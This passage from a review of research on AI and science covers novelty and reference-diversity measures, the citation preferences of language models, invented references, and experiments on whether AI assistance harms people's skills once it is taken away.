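| Doron-Arad and Mossel | Not at all | 2015–2025 | Text that resembles recent papers |
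| Bekkerman and colleagues | Not at all | 2015–2025 | Average distance between random pairs |
| Qian and colleagues | Traces of AI wording | 2021–2025 | Distance from recently funded projects |
| Safari and Babaei | Not at all | 2020–2025 | Distance from the nearest recent articles |

A single change could produce most of these results. Suppose 100 geologists start using the same image-recognition program, each on a different kind of rock, in a discipline that publishes 100,000 papers a year. Each paper cites both geology and computing journals, so it scores high for novelty on journal pairs. The 100 papers lie close together, so their knowledge extent is small. They describe the program in similar words, so the share of matching text goes up. The average distance between two random geology papers doesn't noticeably change. None of these measures shows whether geologists now understand more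 about rocks.

Safari and Babaei distinguish between using AI as a research method, which can let people analyse things they couldn't analyse before, and using a language model to search, frame and write, which can make familiar formulations easier to reproduce. This distinction explains much of the remaining disagreement. They cite Liu and colleagues (2025), who studied more than 32 million papers up to 2019 and linked AI-related research to higher novelty and disruption. That agrees with Ding and colleagues' findings, and both studies deal almost entirely with AI as a method. The evidence linking language models to more conventional work comes mainly from the grant proposals and the story experiment.

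Recent data also mix the two uses together. A chemist who runs no machine learning but drafts every paper with a chatbot belongs to the *non-AI* group in Hao and colleagues' comparison. If chatbots are making everyone's papers more alike, both groups will narrow together, and the gap between them could stay at 4.63% or even shrink. We therefore can't learn much about language models from the generative-era part of that comparison, even with more years of data.

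## Whether AI users read and cite more widely

Papers can grow more alike while their authors draw on a wider range of earlier work. Reference lists record some of what authors consulted, so they provide a separate check on whether AI narrows research. Researchers describe a list by the cited works' age, format (such as books or articles), number of citations from other papers, and spread across fields.

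Two standard formulas measure the spread. If *p* is the share of a list's references that belong to one field, then, adding up over all fields,

entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*

Herfindahl index = Σ *p*²

| Shares of the references in four fields | Entropy | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.39 | 0.25 |
| 70%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.94 | 0.52 |

In the uneven list, the largest field contributes 0.25 to the entropy and the other three contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. The Herfindahl index is 0.49 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.52. A wider spread raises the entropy and lowers the Herfindahl index.

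Unlike those two formulas, the Rao–Stirling index accounts for how different the fields are. It multiplies the shares of each pair of fields by the distance between them and adds up the results. If half of a list is cell biology and half is biochemistry, and the distance between them is 0.2, the index is 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If economics, at a distance of 0.9 from cell biology, replaces biochemistry, the index rises to 0.45, although the entropy stays at 0.69.

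All three measures describe one reference list at a time, so they don't show whether different papers cite the same works. If ten papers each cite the same 40 works, spread evenly over four fields, every list has an entropy of 1.39, but together the papers cite only 40 works instead of a possible 400.

### Early adopters cited younger works and more books

The main evidence that AI users cite more widely comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues' *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted to arXiv, bioRxiv (for biology) and SSRN (mainly for social science and law) between January 2018 and June 2024. To detect LLM-assisted papers, they compared word frequencies in abstracts much as Qian and colleagues did, using GPT-3.5 to rewrite abstracts from before 2023. They counted an author as an adopter from their first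 LLM-assisted paper onward.

After adopting LLMs, authors posted 36.2% more preprints on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar non-adopters. The gain ranged from 23.7% for arXiv authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for bioRxiv authors with Asian names at Asian institutions. We would expect this pattern if LLMs mainly make it easier to write in a second language. But authors count as adopters only once the detector flags one of their papers, and someone in a productive spell posts more papers that it might flag. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge that the date of adoption may depend on productivity, so some of the gain may not be due to LLMs.

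Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex prose has become a misleading sign of quality. Among papers without signs of LLM help, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024, but among LLM-assisted papers they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the ICLR conference showed the same reversal. They conclude that LLMs often make weak work look impressive. Complex prose might also indicate that the model wrote more of the text, and the heaviest users may differ from other authors in ways unrelated to prose. Under either explanation, editors can no longer rely on complex prose to judge quality, and may fall back on the author's reputation.

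To study reading, Kusumegi and colleagues used records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, which show whether the visitor came from Google or Bing. In February 2023 Microsoft added Bing Chat, an assistant built on GPT-4, to Bing. After that, visitors from Bing opened books 26.3% more often than the change among Google's visitors would predict. The median age of the works they opened fell by 0.18 years, and those works had fewer citations.

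This comparison has an advantage over comparing adopters with non-adopters because Microsoft, not the researchers, chose the date. But many Bing visitors presumably never used the chatbot, which would make its effect look smaller, and the chatbot may have attracted different people to Bing.

Citations changed in the same direction. After adopting LLMs, authors cited 11.9% more books, and their median reference was about four and a half months (0.379 years) newer. The works they cited had 2.34% fewer citations on average. On SSRN, neither the change in books nor the change in citation counts was statistically significant.

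Kusumegi and colleagues describe this as a shift towards a more diverse knowledge base. They have good evidence against the fear that early LLM users would flock to famous works, but they would need more to show that references became more diverse. The small drop in the cited works' fame may only reflect their lower age, since younger works have had less time to collect citations. Younger references also aren't necessarily more varied. If every author switched to the same ten recent papers, references would become younger and less cited while the community drew on fewer sources. Some adopters may also have begun to study LLMs, a subject with a very young literature, which would lower the average age of their references.

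### Broader reference lists up to 2025

The data of Kusumegi and colleagues end before the arrival of AI tools that search the literature at length and write a report on it. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) followed 775,323 mostly biomedical scientists through 2025 in *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*. In 2025, 37.4% of references came from outside the citing paper's field, 6.1% higher than the trend from 2011 to 2022 predicts. The diversity of the fields in which a scientist publishes, measured by the Rao–Stirling index, rose from 0.176 in 2022 to 0.199 in 2025, 13% above its trend.

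Zheng and colleagues also measured how far the references in a scientist's new paper lie from those in the same scientist's papers of the previous three years. This distance fell from 0.236 in 2011 to 0.226 in 2022, then rose to 0.242 in 2025. The rise was clearest among advanced scientists (0.223 to 0.256), while the distance for junior scientists hardly changed. Younger scientists show more signs of AI in their writing, so AI use alone can't explain which scientists cited more widely. Senior scientists may be freer to change direction.

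Zheng and colleagues compared scientists whose recent papers had strong signs of AI writing with similar scientists whose papers had few. The first group worked across more fields, but it had already done so before 2023. The gap widened afterwards, which could mean that LLMs help people who like to work across fields, or that these people would have branched out further anyway.

The sample may also exaggerate the general rise. It includes only scientists with at least three papers in PubMed Central between 2023 and 2025, so everyone in it had several chances to touch new fields in those years. The rise remained after adjustment for the number of papers, so the sampling is unlikely to explain all of it.

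Feng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation*, examined 69,209 health informatics papers. LLM-assisted papers had longer reference lists that covered more diverse topics than those of other recent papers, although the papers themselves stayed closer to the centre of their topics. Longer lists slightly raise the Rao–Stirling diversity index by chance. If authors drew references at random from the same mix of topics, doubling a list from 20 to 40 would raise the expected index by about 3%. Feng and colleagues warn that a more diverse bibliography needn't mean deeper synthesis, since authors may add works only loosely connected to their argument.

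### More disruption, with a weaker link to breadth

Yan and Ni (2026), in *AI-assisted writing and the reorganization of scientific knowledge*, estimated the share of each paper's text that resembles LLM output in about two million papers published between 2021 and 2024. They then tested whether the same author's papers in a given field score differently in years when that share is higher. They measured the spread of references over 26 fields and the simplified disruption index, which rises when later papers cite a work without also citing its references.

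The table gives the expected difference between a paper with no LLM-like text and one that consists entirely of it. For a rise of 10 percentage points in LLM-like text, the expected difference is one tenth as large. The months are how long later papers had to cite the work.

| Year published | Disruption, 12 months | Disruption, 18 months | Disruption, 24 months | Entropy of references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
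| 2021 | −0.227 | −0.165 | −0.095 | 1.277 |
| 2022 | −0.049 | −0.002 | 0.074 | 1.225 |
| 2023 | 0.243 | 0.274 | 0.340 | 0.739 |
| 2024 | 0.398 | 0.335 | 0.329 | 0.455 |

The link with disruption turned positive, and the link with breadth weakened by almost two thirds. Yan and Ni suggest that AI may help authors recombine work close to their own field. In 2024, papers with more AI-like text still cited a wider range of fields than others, though by a smaller margin than before. Yan and Ni say they haven't shown such papers becoming narrower in absolute terms.

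Average breadth could even have grown. Suppose the typical share of LLM-like text rises from 5% to 15% while the coefficient linking that share to entropy falls from 1.225 to 0.455. If the link were causal, the contribution of LLM-like text to the average paper's entropy would rise from about 0.06 to 0.07.

The weaker link may also not reflect any change in how people cite. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, so LLM-like text from that year must mostly have been written by people, in a style that evidently went with broad reference lists. After 2022, the papers with LLM-like text also included ordinary papers polished by a chatbot, which would reduce the group's breadth advantage even if every author cited exactly as before. Comparing authors with themselves doesn't solve this, because the meaning of the measure changes between years.

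The disruption result also has problems. About a third of the rise in disruption between 2021 and 2024, measured over 18 months, had already happened by 2022, too early for ChatGPT to explain it. Yan and Ni separately tested the 2021 and 2022 papers alone and found no change between those years, which is hard to reconcile with their main estimates.

Short citation windows make the result harder to interpret. A paper with a single citation after a year scores either −1 or 1. The first people to cite a paper are often its authors and their close colleagues, who know the same background literature and tend to cite it too. Researchers outside this group cite the paper later. A 12-month score therefore depends heavily on who noticed the paper quickly, and it can't show whether the paper will replace earlier work. Using the same window for every year is still sensible, because otherwise recent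 papers would have had less time to be cited.

From 2021 to 2024, the link with disruption rose by 0.63 when measured over a 12-month window, but by only 0.42 over a 24-month window. With the 24-month window, the link was already positive in 2022. The 24-month figure for 2024 covers only papers published by March 6 of that year. The rise may be smaller still with the five-year window that Park and colleagues used.

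AI use could raise a paper's disruption index by changing which references it cites, even if its ideas stay the same. If AI users choose less-cited references, as Kusumegi and colleagues found, later authors who cite an AI user's paper are less likely to cite its references too, which makes the paper look more disruptive.

### Which references language models suggest

The results are less encouraging when models are asked directly for references. Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, gave GPT-4o, without a search tool, the title, abstract and other details of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as each paper had. Of its 274,951 suggestions, 40% to 50% matched a real work. About 90% of those were among the top 10% most cited in their field and year, and over 60% were in the top 1%, more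 than twice the share in the papers' own lists.

A model might remember famous titles correctly and garble obscure ones, which would make the suggestions that match real papers look more famous. Algaba and colleagues therefore compared these suggestions with an equal number of each paper's *most-cited* real references. The model's choices were still more cited. They also included fewer of the authors' own papers, so the model showed less of the human bias toward self-citation but more of the bias toward highly cited work.

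Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, found similarly mixed results with six models. They removed the sentences containing citations from 1,746 language-technology papers published in 2025 and had the models write replacements with the same number of references. The works the models endorsed were up to about 4.5 times as highly cited as those the human authors endorsed. But only 0.5–1.6% of the models' citations were to work by the paper's own authors or their direct collaborators, compared with 7–10% of the human authors' citations. Models could therefore introduce authors to work from outside their own circle.

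The models' citations were also less critical than people's. People used 19% of their citations to disagree with a work or contrast it with their own, compared with 11–17% for the models. Where a person had written a critical sentence, the model's version stayed critical in 35–51% of cases and became an endorsement in 13–31%. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search hardly changed this. An author who accepts such drafts may get less practice in judging other people's work. But some of the models were already dated, and authors can rewrite sentences they disagree with.

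Fame alone doesn't explain the models' preferences. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 120 real papers on one machine-learning technique and kept the titles and abstracts, but hid the citation counts, invented author names and reassigned the years. Each time, a model saw 30 papers at random and could cite at most ten. Across eleven models from three companies, the most-cited tenth of the papers received 23–30% of citations, compared with 15.6% under random selection. The models largely agreed on their favourites, preferring work on core methods to applications. Even the best mixture of models removed less than half of the concentration above the random level.

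Measures of a single list miss this danger, because each list of ten could look varied even if thousands of authors using different chatbots cited the same works. But when Alemohammad and colleagues removed the limit of ten, the models cited 22–27 of the 30 papers and showed no detectable concentration.

Eight human experts did part of the same task, and their choices were no more concentrated than random ones. One person completed 41 of the 53 panels, so this result is weak evidence about experts in general. Random choice is also an odd benchmark, because it is as diverse as possible but involves no judgement. The experts may have had too little basis for choosing, since the task gave them no research question of their own. The experiment is better evidence that models have similar preferences than that people choose better.

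### Invented references

Some of the works AI suggests don't exist, yet they end up cited in papers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references fail to match a database because of typing errors or gaps in the records, so the team counted only the excess over the rate before LLMs. By August 2025 this excess had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central and 1.91% on SSRN. They estimate that the four collections they searched gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers contain only a few. When bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references later appeared in journals, 85% of the invented references were still there.

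Other counts of fabricated references also rise steeply. In a count by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet*, one biomedical paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in early 2026, according to the summary in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The share of affected papers rose from 0.28% to 2.59% in a year, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). The same paper reports that letting models look up sources reduces fabricated references but doesn't eliminate them.

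Zhao and colleagues also found that the *real* references in papers containing invented ones tended to be to more productive and more cited authors than the references in similar papers with lists of the same length. That seems to contradict Kusumegi and colleagues, several of whom also worked on this later paper. Timing may explain much of the difference, since invented references began their steepest rise in mid-2024, just as the earlier paper's data end. Many early adopters probably used LLMs to polish text and chose their own references, whereas authors who publish invented references have clearly let a model choose some of them. Those authors are also less experienced than average, so they don't represent all AI users.

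### Whether a wider list shows wider reading

Long before AI, authors cited works they hadn't read. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) notes that scientists selecting papers for a review usually don't read all of them in full. With AI, a researcher can now get a plausible list of works, with a sentence about each, without opening any of them.

An invented reference is the one case where we can be sure that nobody read the source. We can also use the share of invented references to roughly estimate how many real works authors cite unchecked. Suppose a model invents one in ten of the references it suggests. If 0.39% of references on arXiv are invented, about another 3.5% would be real works that authors took from a model without checking. If better models invent only one in a hundred and the invented share is still 0.39%, the unchecked real works would make up about 39%. A fall in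 invented references would therefore improve accuracy but wouldn't show that authors were reading more.

The arXiv visits that Kusumegi and colleagues analysed are a closer measure of reading than citations are, though someone can download a book and never open it. The choice of measure can change the result. In the experiment reported in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026), news readers with AI search answers read 18.2% fewer articles per search than a control group, but they searched 29.4% more often and so read 5.9% more articles in total. If scientists behave the same way, they may look into more questions while reading less about each, and their reference lists would grow broader whether or not they understood the added works. To test that understanding, someone would have to ask authors to explain, without using AI, the findings of the works they cite and why they trust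 those works.

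## Experiments that test people after the AI is taken away

Reference lists, novelty scores and paper counts describe what people produce while AI is available. Finding out what people can do without it requires taking it away and testing them. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025. In some, people who had practised with AI did worse afterwards, in others there was little difference, and in at least one they did better.

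### Why the control group, the delay and the task matter

In the basic experiment, researchers randomly assign people to practise a task with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average at the start, so if their test scores differ by more than chance would produce, the AI is probably the reason.

These experiments need a group without AI because people improve with practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 people solve puzzles in which they put six objects in order by following logical clues. During the middle 20 minutes, some of them could give up a small number of points to have a simulated AI reveal the correct position of one object. They placed 1.32 more objects correctly per minute at the end than at the start, while people who had no help improved by 1.95. The best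 estimate is therefore that access to this help reduced improvement by 0.63 objects per minute, although a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

A delay before the test matters because some effects wear off quickly. Someone who has just lost access to an AI assistant may be annoyed or not yet used to working alone, and someone who has just struggled through a problem alone may be tired. People may also still remember facts that a chatbot supplied ten minutes ago.

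The test should also set a new task that needs the same skill. People tested on the problem they have just worked on can score well by remembering the answer, whether it came from the AI or their own work, so their scores don't show whether they could solve a different problem. Few experiments so far combine a control group, a delay and a new task.

### Programmers learning an unfamiliar library

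In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs using Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for running several operations at once. None of them had used Trio before. Everyone had instructions and web search, and half also had a GPT-4o assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions on request. All of them then took a quiz about Trio without AI.

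The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The often-quoted "17% lower" is a gap in percentage points, and the AI group's score was about a quarter lower in relative terms. Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The standardised effect was large, at 0.74 SD, but imprecise because the sample was so small, with a rough 95% interval from about 0.2 to 1.3.

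AI users finished only about two minutes sooner on average, a difference well within chance. The gain was small partly because some of them spent up to 11 minutes writing questions. The average may understate the time saved, since four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second program and every AI user finished it. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI users were clearly faster. General Python syntax had been slowing down the people without AI, so Shen and Tamkin added hints about it, and the clear advantage disappeared.

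The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating, but a plausible explanation is that programmers without AI got more practice at debugging. The median programmer without AI ran into three errors while working, compared with one for AI users. More of the errors they met without AI involved Trio's own concepts, and the programmers had to work out the causes.

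This result matters to the erosion argument because finding errors is close to what people must do when they judge an AI's answer. It also resembles Miao Dongjing's prediction that people will lose their sense of where errors might be before they lose the ability to correct them. But the programmers had no Trio skills to lose, so Shen and Tamkin observed a small case of never-skilling. It occurred in people with seven or more years of coding experience as well as in those with less.

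### Fractions, reading and giving up

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited online. In two of them, people worked through fraction problems, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had supplied it with the solutions, so a user could get an answer just by typing "answer?". They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. The third experiment used the same design with reading comprehension.

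| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, others | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, others | Standardised effect on solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% | −0.45 |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% | −0.20 |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% | −0.42 |

Fan's (2026) review of this research, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, summarises the effect as about −0.42, but that figure comes from the reading experiment alone. The second fractions experiment is more trustworthy than the first, and its effect is less than half as large. In the first, Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, a check that AI users could pass by copying answers. About a quarter of the people without AI dropped out of the analysis, compared with 3% of the AI group, so the AI group kept more of its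 weak solvers.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues screened people with a pretest before anyone had AI. They also gave the people without AI a sidebar showing the pretest solutions, which disappeared when the assistant did. Both groups therefore had their screens change at the same moment, so that interruption can't explain the remaining gap between them.

The evidence on giving up is less consistent. AI users skipped more problems in all three experiments, but in the second the difference could easily be due to chance. Skipping also doesn't fully explain why AI users solved fewer problems. In the first experiment, they solved about 71% of the problems they attempted, compared with about 83% for the others, and in the second, about 79% compared with about 83%.

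Participants got the same pay whether or not their answers were right, so they had little reason to persist with a tedious problem, whereas a doctoral student with a thesis to finish has more. They had probably missed some practice that would have sharpened their ability to add fractions, or no longer felt like making the effort, since adults are unlikely to lose that ability in 15 minutes. Liu and colleagues tested everyone immediately, so they can't say whether either effect would have lasted until the next day.

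### A retest after two days

Bergh, Vassar and colleagues (2026), in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, did include a delayed test. They analysed 55 computer science students who wrote three short C programs, using either ChatGPT or a web search with its AI features switched off. The ChatGPT group's programs scored 89% and the web search group's scored 69%. On a quiz immediately afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 41% and the web search group 53%. Two days later, the scores were 39% and 52%.

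The gap was therefore about the same size after 48 hours, and neither group forgot significantly faster. But the quiz mixed general questions with questions about the students' own programs. One question asked them to write down a line of code they had submitted. Straight after the session, 85% of the students without AI did this accurately, compared with 48% of the ChatGPT group. People naturally remember code better when they have written it themselves, so this result doesn't show that the students without AI would have done better on a fourth program. They also had longer to absorb the details, because they spent about 24 minutes on the programs and the ChatGPT group spent about 16.

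Barcaui (2025), which has the longest delay of the experiments Fan reviews, gave 120 undergraduates a surprise test 45 days after they had studied. Those who had used a chatbot freely scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied by traditional means, so at least some losses last too long to be explained by a bad mood.

### Experiments that found gains or no harm

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, got the opposite result. They gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. All could use the web, and some could also use AI. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. On an unannounced test a week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead. They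 also wrote somewhat better essays without AI that day.

The gain was 0.28 standard deviations at first (0.27 in an earlier version of the paper) and 0.21 a week later. Three quarters of the gain therefore lasted when measured in standard deviations, but only just over half lasted in percentage points. The two fractions differ because scores were less spread out on the second test. That test had ten questions and the first had five, and luck usually affects scores less on a longer test.

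Both results are uncertain. If AI had no effect, a gap as large as the one after a week would appear by chance about 7% of the time. Cheating may explain part of the immediate gain, because students who had been allowed AI were more likely to break the rules during the first test. Excluding everyone who admitted doing so cuts that gain to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the second test, so this problem doesn't affect the smaller gain measured there.

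Contractor and Reyes also asked students to estimate AI's effect on their scores. Students who had not been allowed AI guessed that it would have changed their scores by 25.5 points on average. Those who had been allowed AI guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9. This is mild evidence against the idea that AI use leads people to overrate what they have learned, though an average guess can be accurate even when most individual guesses are wrong.

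A larger experiment found no later harm. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a problem at a fictional business and write a reply to their boss. With AI, the advantage of better-educated people shrank from 0.55 SD to 0.14 SD. Everyone then answered questions without AI. People who had used AI scored higher than those who hadn't, by 0.17 SD among the less educated and 0.07 SD among the better educated, though the smaller difference could be due to chance.

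These questions were about the same business problem, and people answered them immediately. The gain came from an open question about the problem's root cause, which the AI had often just explained. Cruces and colleagues therefore write that the gains "carry over" and avoid calling them learning. Their result is good evidence that people who use AI take something in, but it doesn't show that they could diagnose a different business's problem.

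Wu and colleagues tested people on new logic puzzles of the same kind, and the groups were equally accurate. People who had had cheap help took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for people who had had no help and 87 for people whose help had cost more. Any harm was therefore to speed, and only where help was cheap. But about 40% of the people who could ask for help never did, which makes the effect of using it harder to detect.

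Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 SD (95% interval 0.08 to 0.29), so harm is not the typical finding. The average is hard to apply to ordinary chatbots, though, because many experiments in this area use systems restricted or adapted for teaching. Fan also cites a pooled analysis of AI in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, which usually inflates averages.

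### What might explain the disagreement

| Experiment | What participants had reason to do | Time on the task | Test without AI | Effect of access to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Finish fast, for a flat fee | About equal | Questions on the same library, at once | −0.74 SD |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions with pretest | Their best, for a flat fee | Not a focus | New problems, at once | −0.20 SD |
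| Bergh and colleagues | Complete three programs in 30 minutes | 16 minutes with AI, 24 without | Mostly recall of the same task, at once and after two days | −0.71 SD, then −0.77 SD |
| Wu and colleagues | Solve puzzles for a bonus | Fixed at 20 minutes | New puzzles, at once | Equal accuracy, slower after cheap help |
| Contractor and Reyes | Learn a topic, with prizes for good scores | Equal | New questions on the same topic, at once and after a week | +0.28 SD, then +0.21 SD |
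| Cruces and colleagues | Solve a case well, for a bonus | About a minute less with AI | Questions on the same case, at once | +0.17 SD and +0.07 SD |

People's goals seem to matter. Contractor and Reyes told students that their main task was to learn, and rewarded them for test scores. Shen and Tamkin warned programmers that a quiz was coming but told them to work as fast as possible. A person who wants to learn can ask AI to explain a difficult point, but being in a hurry is a strong reason to use the AI's code without studying it.

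Time may also matter. Most of Contractor and Reyes's students used the full 35 minutes with or without AI, and those with access to AI spent a larger share of it reading and searching. Outside the laboratory, people can also use AI to stop early, as the students in Bergh and colleagues' study did. But time can't be the whole explanation, because Shen and Tamkin's two groups spent about the same time but learned different amounts.

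The tests also measured different things. Someone who reads a chatbot's explanation of gene editing may well remember it. Debugging is more of a practical skill, and people may have to get stuck to learn it. If so, AI could help people learn facts about a field while slowing their development of the practical skills that research also needs. This fits Shen and Tamkin's and Contractor and Reyes's results, but the experiments differ in so many other ways that it remains a guess. An experiment could test this by teaching the same people both facts and debugging.

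### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

Several teams report that people who ask AI for explanations learn more than people who ask it for answers. Most of this evidence compares people who chose how to use AI rather than being randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them into six patterns:

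| How the programmers used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Had it write code, then asked about that code | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
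| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |

The 12 people in the last three rows averaged 69%, about the same as programmers without AI. Asking for explanations may have prevented the loss, or the abler or keener programmers may have been the ones who asked. If those 12 were the better half of the AI group, they should be compared with the better half of the group without AI, which would average around 85% on a bell curve with this experiment's spread of scores. In that case, even the people who asked for explanations lost something. The true effect is probably somewhere between these two cases, but groups of two to seven people are too small to show where.

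Liu and colleagues' second experiment gives some evidence of this kind of selection. People who said they had used AI mainly to get answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they had used it for hints or clarification solved 76%. People who never had access solved 77%. But people who had access and said they hadn't used it solved 89%. The assistant is unlikely to have taught people who didn't use it, so most of their 12-point lead over the people without access must come from existing differences between the groups or from chance.

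The pretest didn't reveal this, because the people who ignored the AI scored about as well as everyone else. Yet they improved by 11 points between the two tests, while people without access to the AI improved by only 1. Three easy problems can measure whether someone knows how to subtract fractions, but not how patient or determined they are. So controlling for earlier scores is not enough to make self-selected groups comparable.

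Other experiments found similar associations. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, the students who had AI do the writing submitted the best essays in the first session, 1.5 SD above the students without AI, but their advantage was gone a week later. These students made up 9% of AI users, probably six or seven people. Cruces and colleagues found that among people who got a lot of help, those who spent longer on the task wrote replies no better than those who spent less time, but did much better afterwards without AI. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, people who spent a larger share of their time thinking before they asked for help tended to improve more, but the number of times they asked was not associated with improvement.

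The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because selection could push them all in the same direction. Conscientious people may spend longer, ask for more explanations and score higher in every experiment.

Experiments that randomly assign *how* people use AI give better evidence. Fan describes the best-known case, an experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students. Some practised with ordinary GPT-4, and others with a version that gave hints and held back solutions. The ordinary version raised practice scores by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17%, relative to students who never had AI. (This 17% is a relative fall, unlike the 17 percentage points in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.) The version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did no detectably worse on the exam.

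The hints therefore removed most or all of the harm. The practice scores alone would have suggested a large benefit, but students who did more than twice as well in practice did not do detectably better than others in the exam.

Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including this one, that randomly steered people towards different uses of the same tool. In four of them, people steered towards working with the AI, instead of letting it do the work, scored higher on later tests. The gains ranged from 0.13 to 0.78 SD, and three of the four were below 0.25. In the fifth, students learned no more from a tutor designed to guide them than from plain ChatGPT. In the sixth, students who received written guidance pasted fewer questions into the chatbot, but their exam scores didn't rise. We would expect this if pasting questions is partly a sign of a weaker or less interested student, and only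 partly a cause of poor learning.

Most of these comparisons are between two ways of using AI. They provide fairly good evidence that people learn more when the AI holds back answers than when it gives them freely, but they don't generally show that people learn as much with an AI that guides them as they do working alone.

### The stock–formation gap

Fan distinguishes two states to explain why this research and records of everyday AI use seem to conflict. Someone who has largely acquired a subject's skills and uses AI to apply them is in the *stock* state for that subject, while someone still acquiring them is in the *formation* state. A person's state depends on the subject, so an experienced programmer learning Trio is in the stock state for Python and the formation state for Trio.

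The *stock–formation gap* is a gap in measurement. AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, mostly with skilled workers, to learn what people use AI for and what it produces, but not whether anyone becomes more capable. Experiments can measure this, but only for about a thousand people at most, usually students or beginners. Fan found no research at any meaningful scale that links how individuals use general-purpose assistants to their later performance without AI.

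To keep the quantities apart, Fan gives each a symbol:

- *Z* is the kind of help that the researchers or designers provide, such as full answers or hints.
- *A* is the share of the thinking that the person actually does, for example in planning, writing and checking.
- *Y* is the immediate result, such as an essay or a program.
- *K*₀ and *K*₁ are what the person can do without AI before and after a period of use, including on new problems and after a delay.

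The change in unaided ability is Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀, where *K*₀ is ability before using the AI and *K*₁ is ability afterward. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, both versions of the AI raised *Y*, performance with the AI, but only one led to lower scores than the control group's on an exam taken without it.

The distinction between *Z* and *A* matters because researchers can assign a tool but can't assign thinking. A student can click through hints until they add up to an answer, and another can take a full solution and check every line. Fan therefore grades designs by how well they isolate the effect of the kind of help:

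| Tier | What the researchers control | Examples | What the design can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The kind of help people get, assigned at random | Bastani and colleagues | Whether hints and answers have different effects |
| 2 | Who gets access to AI, assigned at random; people choose how to use it | Shen and Tamkin; Liu and colleagues; Contractor and Reyes | Whether access has an effect; only an association for each style of use |
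| 3 | Nothing; they study records of ordinary use | Logs from chatbots and learning platforms | What people do, and at best how it relates to later results |

This order is sensible for judging claims about *how* to use AI, but it is not a general ranking of quality. A second-tier experiment can show as conclusively as a first-tier one whether giving people an ordinary chatbot changes what they can later do alone. No experiment in any tier assigned *A*, so the popular explanation that learning depends on who does the thinking is still a hypothesis, though a likely one.

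Fan's first tier also includes experiments that measure different things. In one, students who received direct feedback from AI had about three times the odds of revising their essays as students who received only questions to reflect on. That suggests beginners can get too little help as well as too much, but revising an essay isn't a test of what someone can do alone. In another, 968 people practised empathic conversation, doing all of the talking themselves while the AI coached them by commenting on their attempts. This improved their skill by 0.98 SD.

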